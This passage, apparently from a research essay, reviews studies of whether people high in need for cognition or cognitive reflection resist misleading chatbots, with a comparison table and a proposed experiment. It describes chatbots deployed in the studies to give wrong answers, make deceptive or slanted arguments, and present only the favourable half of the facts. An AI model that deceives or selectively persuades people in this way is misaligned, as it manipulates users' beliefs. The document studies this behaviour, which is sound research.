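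The chatbots' arguments weren't always strong either. Software that looks for logical fallacies found them in 14.5% of the chatbots' messages and 17% of the participants'. Carrillo and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which people more readily accepted poorly justified arguments that matched their attitudes, but those who were better at scientific reasoning were better at spotting fallacies. If need for cognition made the Italian participants more open to good arguments and less open to bad ones, a single rating of opinion change would combine the two effects.

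Other persuasion experiments provide more evidence about knowledge than about careful thinking. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots' advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and Fisher and colleagues found weak evidence that knowledge of AI helped people resist a biased chatbot. A knowledgeable person may resist because she already knows the other side's case, even if she reads no more carefully than anyone else.

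### One ability or two?

Catching a wrong answer seems to require comparing it with something the reader knows or can work out, whereas resisting a one-sided argument requires thinking of facts that nobody has mentioned. Careful people might therefore be better at catching wrong answers but no better at resisting one-sided arguments. They might even be worse at resisting them if they give full weight to each fact the argument presents.

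The four main studies give this idea only partial support.

| Study | What "careful" meant | What was misleading | How careful people differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | High need for cognition or fluid intelligence | Wrong answers to puzzles | Wrong answers hurt their accuracy less |
| Danry and colleagues | High cognitive reflection | Wrong verdicts on headlines, some with explanations | No significant difference |
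| Yeo and colleagues | High cognitive reflection | Deceptive arguments, some false and some slanted | They changed their opinions less |
| Carrillo and colleagues | High need for cognition | Nothing by design, though some messages contained fallacies | They reported changing their opinions more |

The results for puzzles and the Italian conversations fit the idea, but those for headlines and deceptive arguments don't. Both results that fit are based on measures of need for cognition, and the other two on measures of cognitive reflection, so the pattern could come from the traits rather than the tasks. People who enjoy thinking may be more willing to consider a new argument, while people who are good at resisting a tempting answer may be more inclined to reject it.

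The studies also measured different outcomes. Shaw and Nave used puzzles with correct answers, so they could tell when a participant had made a mistake. Carrillo and colleagues had only participants' own reports of how much their opinions had changed. A careful person who answered more puzzles correctly and reported changing her mind more often might be reasoning well in both cases.

A direct test would give the same people both tasks and measure both traits. In one task, a chatbot would make some false claims. In the other, it would present only the favourable half of a balanced set of true facts, so that the experimenters knew how far a fully informed person should change their view. The experimenters would tell some participants beforehand that the chatbot had instructions to leave out the other side.

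If careful people changed their views more than others did in response to the selected facts, they would be more exposed in the way the example suggests. If the notice then brought them back to their original views, their reasoning would have been sound, and they would just have lacked information about the speaker.
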